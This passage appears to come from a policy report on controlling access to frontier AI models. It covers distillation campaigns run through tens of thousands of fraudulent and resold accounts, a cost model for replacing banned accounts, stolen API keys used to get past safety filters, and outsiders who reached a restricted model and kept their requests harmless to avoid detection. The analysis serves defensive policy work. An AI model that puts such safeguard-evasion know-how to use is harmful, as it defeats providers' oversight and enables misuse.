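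This should work well when the customer is honest and the abuser is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. The hospital's security team can tell better than Anthropic whether a strange request came from a colleague. But if the customer is the abuser, the warning goes to the abuser, and Anthropic's enforcement systems would have to act without anyone at Anthropic reading the evidence. The compromise therefore depends on choosing the right customers, as trusted-access programs do.

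In November, the default retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 was still 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible companies could have zero retention for their internal applications while they waited for the new system. Filters and enforcement still applied to their traffic, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement if it found misuse.

Thirty days of retention would have covered the ten-day GTG-1002 investigation and the three weeks of attacks using a stolen key. It is less useful against someone who works slowly for half a year, since most of the evidence will be gone unless a filter flagged it at the time. There is little evidence yet on how much retention helps. Anthropic reported no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation case. But Fable had been available for less than three months of that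 period, and its filters were stricter than those on other models.

### When the customer has not misused the model

A provider can also cut off a customer for reasons that have little to do with how the customer used the model. Cursor, a popular coding tool, let developers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. In June 2026, SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk controls, agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report on the dispute.

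On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to distrust of the new owner. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of any wrongdoing and praised its team.

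The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for and proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones. OpenAI mentioned Astra in particular, saying that stronger models made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used them.

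The decision also helped OpenAI's business, because its own Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI's distrust may still be real, since a company that believed a partner had twice broken its terms would have reason to withdraw even if it sold no coding tool. Either motive could explain the decision, so we can't tell from the decision alone which one mattered more.

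Cursor's cutoff differed from a ban mainly in the notice it received. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as soon as it found them, while Cursor had eleven weeks to prepare. Neither could make its provider continue the service. Cursor's users lost less than Cursor did because, according to IDC, they could still use supported OpenAI models in the tool with their own API keys. OpenAI would then have a direct account for each user that it could monitor and, if necessary, close.

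## How easily do new accounts and resellers get around the controls?

Cursor can't return to OpenAI under another name, but a banned user may open a new account, and a company that a provider refuses to serve may buy access from a reseller, a service that sells access through accounts it controls. In the best-documented case, from February 2026, three Chinese AI companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China.

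### Sixteen million exchanges

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Anthropic, all three wanted Claude's answers for distillation and concentrated on what Claude does best, such as writing code and operating other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those topics.

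The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

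Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. At 4,000 requests a minute, the limit on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, one account could send that many short requests in about ten seconds. Some accounts were busier. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each, though 3,400 requests is still less than a minute's allowance. A cap on each account would have had to be extremely low to interfere.

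### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans.

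These clues are much stronger evidence than a shared internet address alone. But only Anthropic can see the logs, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of its counts or of the links to the three firms. Separating distillation requests from a reseller's other traffic takes judgement, and Anthropic gave its totals without a margin of error.

The company also had reasons to publicise the case. Anthropic used the announcement to argue for US export controls on AI chips, as a memo from Fudan University (2026) points out. Music publishers are also suing it, alleging that it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence. The lawsuits make it awkward for Anthropic to argue that training on other people's work needs permission, but they have no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

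None of the three firms had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either. It quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September.

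*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless on 9 September and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and distils its own models, but it objects to fake accounts and large-scale copying without permission. A convincing rebuttal would therefore have to explain the accounts.

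The ministry was answering three US agencies that had backed the accusation the day before. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and covers copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in February, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

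The agencies presumably relied partly on what the companies told them, so it is hard to tell how independent their assessment is. It also contains at least one wrong date, since it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The mistake doesn't make the accusation false, but it is careless in a document that supports such a serious charge.

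### Larger campaigns after February

The copying continued after Anthropic's February announcement. On 10 June Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). In September Anthropic reported campaigns since the announcement by seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

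In some cases Anthropic reported both the number of accounts and the number of exchanges, which allows an estimate of the average number of exchanges per account.

| Campaign in 2026 | Length | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 45 days | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
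| Zhipu, June | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

The Zhipu row counts only exchanges in which the company cleaned up reasoning it had extracted from Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days. If they all went through the 273 accounts, each account handled about 1,100 a day.

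Even that is fewer requests than the API allows in 20 seconds. A monthly spending cap might be more effective. An account that kept up Alibaba's peak rate would send about 26,000 requests a month and reach the lowest tier's $500 cap if each request cost two cents. An account sending 26 requests a day would reach the cap only if each request cost more than 60 cents.

Alibaba's totals also suggest that bans did little to reduce its traffic. Anthropic observed over 151 million Alibaba exchanges from May to July. If Anthropic's two counts are comparable, at most 28.8 million came before 6 June, leaving at least 122 million for the remaining 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day. The rate was 640,000 a day in the period Anthropic described to the senators. Either daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic reported the campaign, or Anthropic had missed much of the traffic in June.

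Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were apparently using the same resellers.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. These customers got around Anthropic's regional ban without trying to, and probably without knowing it. They included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

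### What it costs to replace banned accounts

Suppose that someone wants to send *V* requests a day and can send *q* a day from each account. They need *V*/*q* accounts at a time. If an account lasts *L* days on average before the provider closes it, they have to replace *V*/(*qL*) accounts a day. If each replacement costs *c*, the daily cost is

*Vc* / (*qL*),

with the provider's usage charges on top.

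In an example with invented numbers, an abuser who sends 100,000 requests a day under a daily quota of 500 per account needs 200 accounts. If accounts last ten days and cost $5 each, the abuser replaces 20 a day for $100. If they last two days and cost $50 each, the abuser replaces 100 a day for $5,000. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and cost $5 per million tokens, the usage charges would be $500 a day. Replacing accounts would add a fifth to that bill in the first case and cost ten times as much as the usage in the second.

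In the formula, usage caps lower *q*, identity verification raises *c*, and faster detection and revocation shorten *L*. Halving *q*, halving *L* or doubling *c* doubles the cost.

Raising *c* is more practical than lowering the cap. Alibaba's accounts averaged 26 exchanges a day in the spring, so a cap would have had to be 13 a day to double the number of accounts it needed. An honest customer's code-reviewing agent that sends six requests a minute would reach that cap in just over two minutes. Raising *c* with an identity check burdens honest customers less, because they go through the check once, while an abuser has to get through it again for every new account.

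An abuser can also lower *q* to try to raise *L*. An account that sends fewer requests looks more like an ordinary customer and may survive longer, which is probably why these campaigns spread their traffic so thinly. The abuser cares about *qL*, the number of requests an account delivers before it is shut down, because replacing accounts costs *c*/(*qL*) per request. If the February accounts were all new and delivered 670 exchanges each, an account price of $5 would add about 0.75 cents to each exchange, and a price of $50 would add about 7.5 cents.

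At $50 each, the 24,000 accounts would have cost $1.2 million. That is a lot for a scammer, but OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, according to Music Business Worldwide. A company trying to save much of that expense could easily afford the accounts.

The formula assumes the provider closes accounts one at a time, so it works badly when the provider closes many at once. A provider that finds a shared payment method may close thousands in an afternoon. The abuser then needs spare accounts ready, as Alibaba had, and has to pay for them in advance. The formula also works badly if the price of accounts rises with demand. An abuser can easily find one person who will sit for a face scan, but not a hundred new people every day.

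Other abusers pay much less than the formula implies. Anthropic reports that resellers use fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, so someone else pays the usage charges. A reseller also spreads the cost of its accounts over all its customers. Someone who needs only ten answers has to buy a whole account, not the fraction the formula gives, but a $50 account is still cheap for that person.

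### What fake accounts sell for

Researchers have measured one part of *c*, the cost of passing a check by text message. Many websites send a code to a new user's phone to check that the account belongs to someone with a real phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, describes a market that sells access to numbers for this purpose. The paper introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of this access in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

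They collected a year of prices from four vendors. A number typically cost less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Jon Roozenbeek, a Cambridge lecturer and one of the authors, called the costs "absolutely trivial". The average price was eight cents for Facebook, ten for X and Instagram and twelve for Amazon, according to bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*

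Prices differ more between countries. According to the University of Cambridge, a check costs almost as little in the United States and Britain as in Russia, but much more in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, gives prices of nearly $5 for Japan and around $3 for Australia. Identity rules for SIM cards therefore seem to raise the price considerably, though the index can't separate their effect from that of expensive cards. A website that accepts numbers from every country gains little from Japan's rules, because buyers will choose numbers from a cheaper country.

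The price of a phone number also depends on the website. A US number that works for WhatsApp cost around $3, while one for X cost about eight cents. The researchers attribute the gap to stricter vetting by messaging apps.

At ten cents per account, the abuser who replaces 20 accounts a day would pay $2 a day. All 24,000 accounts from February would have cost $2,400. A text-message check alone is therefore almost no obstacle to a company.

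People also sell accounts that have passed stronger checks, at higher prices. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found established Google advertising accounts on sale for between £5 and €300. Another seller offered TikTok accounts it described as already verified under China's real-name rules. If verified AI accounts cost €300 and lasted two days, the abuser in the expensive example would have to spend €30,000 a day. But DomainTools' prices and the Cambridge averages above are not for accounts with AI providers, so nobody can yet say how much OpenAI's or Anthropic's identity checks have raised *c*.

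### What resellers sell

Most of a reseller's customers are probably not distilling anything. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unauthorized resellers in the code that researchers publish with their papers. In papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used a reseller. They then searched for the resellers' web addresses in other projects and identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where the official services are restricted, such as China.

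A provider can ban a reseller's accounts but would struggle to find anyone to sue. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and only one reseller had a valid company registration. Four of the resellers had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether buyers got the models they paid for. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and compared the answers with known "fingerprints" of different models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers resembled a different model from the one advertised. In tests on services whose true model was known, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, so the team would have expected about one false alarm if all 24 had been honest.

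Customers who get a cheaper substitute from a reseller have not really got around the provider's controls, so it matters how many resellers delivered the real company's models. The detailed results give a rough answer. Of the 24 combinations, 18 were for models from OpenAI or Google. Three of these matched an open-weight model from another company, including two in which buyers who paid for GPT-5 apparently got a small Chinese model. The other 15 matched an OpenAI or Google model, although four matched the wrong one. Most of these buyers seem to have reached the company whose model they wanted, but the test covered only three resellers, and a fingerprint match is not proof.

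A model can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse through a reseller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers, even though the test identified it as the right model in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why.

Resellers have since moved on to stronger models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by sending the same requests to them and to the official APIs. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. They may have padded the bill or added their own text to each request. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to a request, which could cancel out an advertised discount.

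Customers may also be giving away their conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from data vendors, which came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax allegedly ran its own reseller through a shell company, offering only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that does this can collect training data from its customers, and their payments could cancel out *c* in the formula altogether.

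Resellers also weaken the controls aimed at dangerous users. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them, a virologist, used Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Verifying the account holder's identity would have given Anthropic no information about the virologist. In another case, a Chinese app studio used resellers to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

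### What providers can do about it

After the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it was also trying to link a reseller's accounts to one organization and act against them together instead of banning them one by one. When it sees signs of resale, it can require identity verification and ban the accounts that fail. These measures shorten *L* and raise *c* in the formula, mainly for suspicious accounts.

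A provider can also make a model's answers less useful to a copier. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its transcripts less useful as training data however many accounts the copier has. Anthropic's cyber filters on Fable had a similar effect, and Zhipu gave up trying to copy the model's security skills. But Zhipu's staff then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

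The US agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These signs fit the campaigns well, but they also fit an honest firm that sets up a coding agent on its first day and leaves it running all night.

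The agencies suggest that providers could quietly send suspected copiers to a weaker model, limit how deeply the model reasons for them, or vary its style. A copier who notices a ban will switch accounts, while one who doesn't notice a secret change may waste money on poor training data. But an honest firm suspected by mistake would pay for a strong model, get a weak one and not know to appeal. An identity check is fairer to customers who are only under suspicion, because they know about it and can pass it. Secret changes are easier to defend once the provider has confirmed the abuse.

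### Sharing warning signs between companies

A reseller that spreads its traffic over four providers may look unremarkable to each of them. If the providers compare payment details, internet addresses and patterns of requests, they can see that the accounts belong together, and once one provider catches an account, the linked accounts at the others may last only hours. Sharing this information would shorten *L* and could make it harder for a copier to move to whichever company has the weaker defences, as Zhipu did.

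Anthropic began giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities in February. It has since agreed with OpenAI and Google to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Music Business Worldwide. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in their advisory that such sharing include cloud platforms and the services that route requests to many companies' models. Those services would have useful information because a copier may switch between cloud companies and intermediaries to reach Claude.

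In Anthropic's view, antitrust law hinders competitors from sharing information about customers because they could also use it to divide up a market or shut someone out. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make sharing easier. Congress could limit the sharing to evidence of fraud, excluding prices and ordinary customers' business.

Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flags a start-up in Singapore as a reseller and passes on its payment details, the start-up could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini in the same week. It would then have to appeal to three companies, two of which may know only that Anthropic suspected it. The companies could avoid much of this harm by treating a shared warning as a reason to investigate an account and closing the account only on their own evidence.

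## How much do stolen credentials undo?

An abuser who gets into someone else's account doesn't need to open a fraudulent one. The account may have a verified owner, a clean history and high limits, and the provider bills the owner for whatever the abuser does.

### Enrollment and login

An identity check at enrollment establishes who opened an account, and a login check is supposed to establish that the same person has come back. Suppose a security analyst at a hospital passes OpenAI's ID check in March and joins its trusted-access program. In June she types her password into a fake login page, and the next day someone logs in with it. That person may be a thief, who now gets the looser safeguards that OpenAI granted the analyst because of her passport and her job.

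Careful vetting makes an approved account with a weak password a more attractive target, because approved accounts are hard to get honestly. An attacker gains little by stealing an ordinary account if they can easily open one themselves.

An API key works without a login. Often nobody is at a keyboard when the hospital's software sends its key, so the provider can't require a face or fingerprint scan. Anyone who copies the key gets the access the hospital gained by passing the provider's checks.

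Most of the other controls still apply to the thief. Someone who steals a key from a customer on OpenAI's Build tier can't spend much more than $500 a month and gets the usual refusals. On the Grow tier, though, the cap is $200,000.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four of the people behind a network it calls Storm-2139. The four appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

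According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a criminal network collected publicly exposed customer credentials and used them to get into AI accounts. They then altered the services to get past the safeguards and resold access, with instructions for making forbidden content. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft did not accuse the customers whose credentials the network used of wrongdoing, so stricter identity checks on them would not have helped.

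Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It also describes tools adapted for Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services, so the problem was not limited to Azure. Three of the seven users whom Microsoft sued under placeholder names gained access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

Little has been published about the cost to victims. According to an email to Microsoft's lawyers, one of the network's services had more than 3,500 users and the group had potentially stolen millions from Azure. But several emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other, so the figures are weak evidence. They are also allegations in a civil suit, and the complaint does not prove them.

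The lawsuit produced results that account bans could not. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and the first filing helped the company identify people involved. Microsoft dropped its claims against one person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and it was preparing to refer others to the police in several countries. Microsoft says the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent to the group. Its evidence is that members turned on one another and posted its lawyers' personal details online. This shows that they were rattled, but not that thefts fell afterwards.

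### How many keys are exposed?

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. It reported almost 23.8 million passwords, keys and similar secrets in code published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, during 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that this is a vendor's measurement, not a census. The total depends on what the company's software recognises and how it treats duplicates, and finding a secret doesn't show that it still worked or that anyone misused it.

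An academic study, *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), gives a much smaller figure that is easier to interpret. The researchers searched the home pages of about 10 million websites, as they stood in September 2025, for keys to 14 services, of which OpenAI was the only specialist AI company. They checked with each service whether the keys still worked, and found 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI on 256 websites.

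That is only about one website in 40,000, though a thief needs only one key. The figure is a minimum, because the team didn't look beyond home pages or check keys for Anthropic or most other AI providers. It also doesn't show how many of the keys thieves had used.

The search also found 856 strings that had the format of an OpenAI key but did not work. For services with distinctive key formats, including OpenAI, Demir and colleagues attribute such failures to keys that had already been revoked or replaced. If so, more than four out of five exposed OpenAI keys no longer worked when the researchers tested them. The keys that still worked could have been public for some time. Across all 14 services, exposed keys stayed on public pages for an average of 12 months, although OpenAI's tended to disappear sooner.

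Most owners who replied to the researchers' warnings hadn't known about the exposure. A common cause was the software that packs a website's code into files for visitors' browsers and can include secrets meant to stay on the company's server. Nearly a quarter of the exposed OpenAI keys appeared in material that websites had loaded from elsewhere.

AI applications leak keys too. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) studied programs that people share on Hugging Face and a similar site, Replicate, and found 3,418 different leaked credentials in 4,846 of them. OpenAI keys were common but not among the top three types, so there were probably fewer than 125. The study also found 138 applications that recorded sensitive credentials, such as OpenAI keys, in their logs. Even a careful customer could lose a key this way after entering it into somebody else's program.

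### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

The outsiders who used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model apparently relied on a person who already had some access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person and documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Bloomberg also received screenshots and a live demonstration.

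Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes the source's account of how the group gained access. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group combined this access with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to work out where Anthropic had put the new model. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

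Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems. It neither confirmed nor denied most of the source's account. In late April, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access.

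It is fairly well established that some outsiders used the model, but there is no public evidence that they attacked anything with it. The source said they had stuck to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. That makes the incident less alarming, but it also exposes a weakness in monitoring, because a filter for dangerous requests will not detect an unauthorized person who makes only ordinary ones.

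If the source is right, Anthropic's permissions may also have been too broad, because a contractor hired to evaluate other models should not have had permission to use Mythos. But the contractor's work might have included Mythos, in which case the permissions were right and the failure was sharing the access.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He may be right. In a hypothetical case where 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 300 people it is 26%. The number of people with access therefore matters more than the number of approved organizations, which was about 50.

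Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, since a random online forum had managed it. A government's hackers are surely more capable than the forum's members, but his conclusion is a guess that he offered no evidence for.

### Which thefts each defence stops

Providers and customers have five main defences against stolen credentials. Each works against some thefts and does little about others.

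| Defence | Password typed into a fake login page | API key published by mistake | Intruder on the customer's own server | Approved user who shares access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware passkey | Stops the thief | No effect | No effect on API keys | Makes sharing less convenient |
| Key limited to one project | No effect | Limits what the thief can reach | Limits what the thief can reach | Limits what the user can share |
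| Allowlist of network addresses | No effect if it covers only API requests | Stops use from elsewhere | No effect | Stops direct use from elsewhere |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect | Credential has usually expired | Little effect, since the intruder can take the next one | Little effect |
| Leak scanning and revocation | No effect | Stops the thief if the scan finds the key | No effect | No effect |

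Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its trusted-access program to log in with a hardware passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members can use any compatible security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Those who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but with only an ordinary account's access to models.

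The device holds a secret that never leaves it. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random number, the device signs it with the secret, and OpenAI checks the signature against a public code it stored when the member registered the device. The member has no password to give away, and a recorded signature can't be reused because the number changes at each login. The signature is also tied to the website's address, so one made for a fake login page won't work on the real one.

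A passkey shows that the device is present, which is good but imperfect evidence that its owner is. Someone who steals the device may still need its PIN, but malicious software on a computer where the user has already logged in may be able to use the account without the device. Passkeys also don't protect API keys, because software that runs unattended can't wait for someone to touch a device.

### Making a stolen API key less useful

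A provider can reduce the damage from a stolen key by limiting what each key can access. OpenAI allows access to GPT-6 Cyber through an API key only if the key belongs to a project where Daybreak Red is switched on, and that project can't be the organization's default one. Someone who stole the key for a hospital's patient chatbot would therefore still face the standard safeguards, but someone who stole a key from the security team's project would get everything that project allows.

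Demir and colleagues measured how much damage a broad key can do by checking 119 exposed GitHub credentials. Together these opened 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, and a single credential opened 3,496. Several owners told the researchers that an exposed key was harmless, then learned that it allowed more than they had intended. Demir and colleagues recommend that services give each new key minimal permissions and make customers ask for more.

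An allowlist of network addresses stops a thief from copying the hospital's key and using it from another country. That is presumably why OpenAI requires one by default for API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, where one stolen key could do the most harm. But an allowlist doesn't stop an intruder who controls one of the hospital's servers, or an employee who passes on requests for friends, because both send their requests from an approved address.

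Allowlists suit a hospital whose software runs on a few servers, but not a company that has put the key in its website's code. Visitors' browsers could connect from any address, so the company would have to allow them all. Of the owners who explained their leaks to Demir and colleagues, about 30% were using the exposed key in visitors' browsers on purpose. They would do better to keep the key on their own server and have the website send requests through that server.

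Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the hospital replaces a key every 30 days and the key leaks at a random moment, the thief has it for 15 days on average. If the credential lasts an hour, the average is half an hour, and a credential that leaks into a public file will probably expire before anyone finds it. With hourly credentials, the attackers who used one stolen key for about three weeks in 2026 would have needed about 500 of them. But an intruder who stays inside the hospital's system could collect each new credential, as could anyone who steals whatever the software uses to request them.

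### Finding leaked keys

Companies can also search for leaked keys and disable them. GitHub scans the code people publish there, and Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable leaked keys or warn their owners, according to Demir and colleagues. This method works even for customers who took no precautions.

Scanners can miss exposed keys if they search the wrong places. Of the keys exposed in websites' scripts, 62% were in files that build tools had bundled for visitors, so a search of the original source code would probably have missed them. One developer admitted to disguising a key so that scanning tools wouldn't flag it. AI agents add new places where keys can leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. A skill can contain a key within ordinary sentences or print it where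 the model reads it, and existing detectors do not cover these routes.

Finding an exposed key does little good unless someone revokes it. When Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of affected websites, about half of the exposed keys disappeared from the pages within two weeks, but only 26% stopped working. After almost six months, 56% still worked. OpenAI keys had the highest removal rate of any service, 71% within those two weeks, but many owners left the key active. Removing a key from a page doesn't protect it, because anyone who copied it earlier still has it and archives may have kept the old page.

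The provider can disable the key itself without waiting for the owner. It also doesn't need to find the right person to warn, which the researchers often failed to do; 58% of their 9,746 emails bounced. But disabling the key may break the hospital's software without notice. A provider could lower the key's spending limit at once, tell the account's administrators, and revoke the key a day later. If the key makes the model refuse less, the provider should probably revoke it immediately and notify the administrators afterwards.

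### The approved user who shares access

These defences do little to stop someone who passes every check from letting a friend use the account. The analyst can touch her passkey and then hand her friend the laptop. OpenAI bans sharing Daybreak access, but it can enforce the ban only if it finds out about the sharing.

Named accounts help a little, because an investigator can trace the use to a person with something to lose. Bloomberg's source, apparently the contractor, asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. That fear didn't prevent the sharing, but it may deter other people.

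The provider and the customer can reduce the risk from stolen credentials by giving fewer people access, limiting each person to the models the job requires, and removing access when the job ends. They can look for signs that someone else is using an account, such as logins from two cities at once, as well as for dangerous requests. Looking for these signs would have been a better way to notice people using Mythos to build websites. It would also flag an honest analyst who logs in from a hotel while her software keeps running at the hospital, so a person should check before cutting her off. With contractors, the person checking may work for a third company, and Anthropic would depend on its vendor to know who was supposed to be logged in.

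## What happened when a government ordered access cut for some users only?

Providers usually decide for themselves whom to cut off, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same evening.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited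 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The licence had to be "individually-validated", which might suit a company shipping machine tools to a few buyers but not one with customers all over the world.

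The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It kept its other models running.

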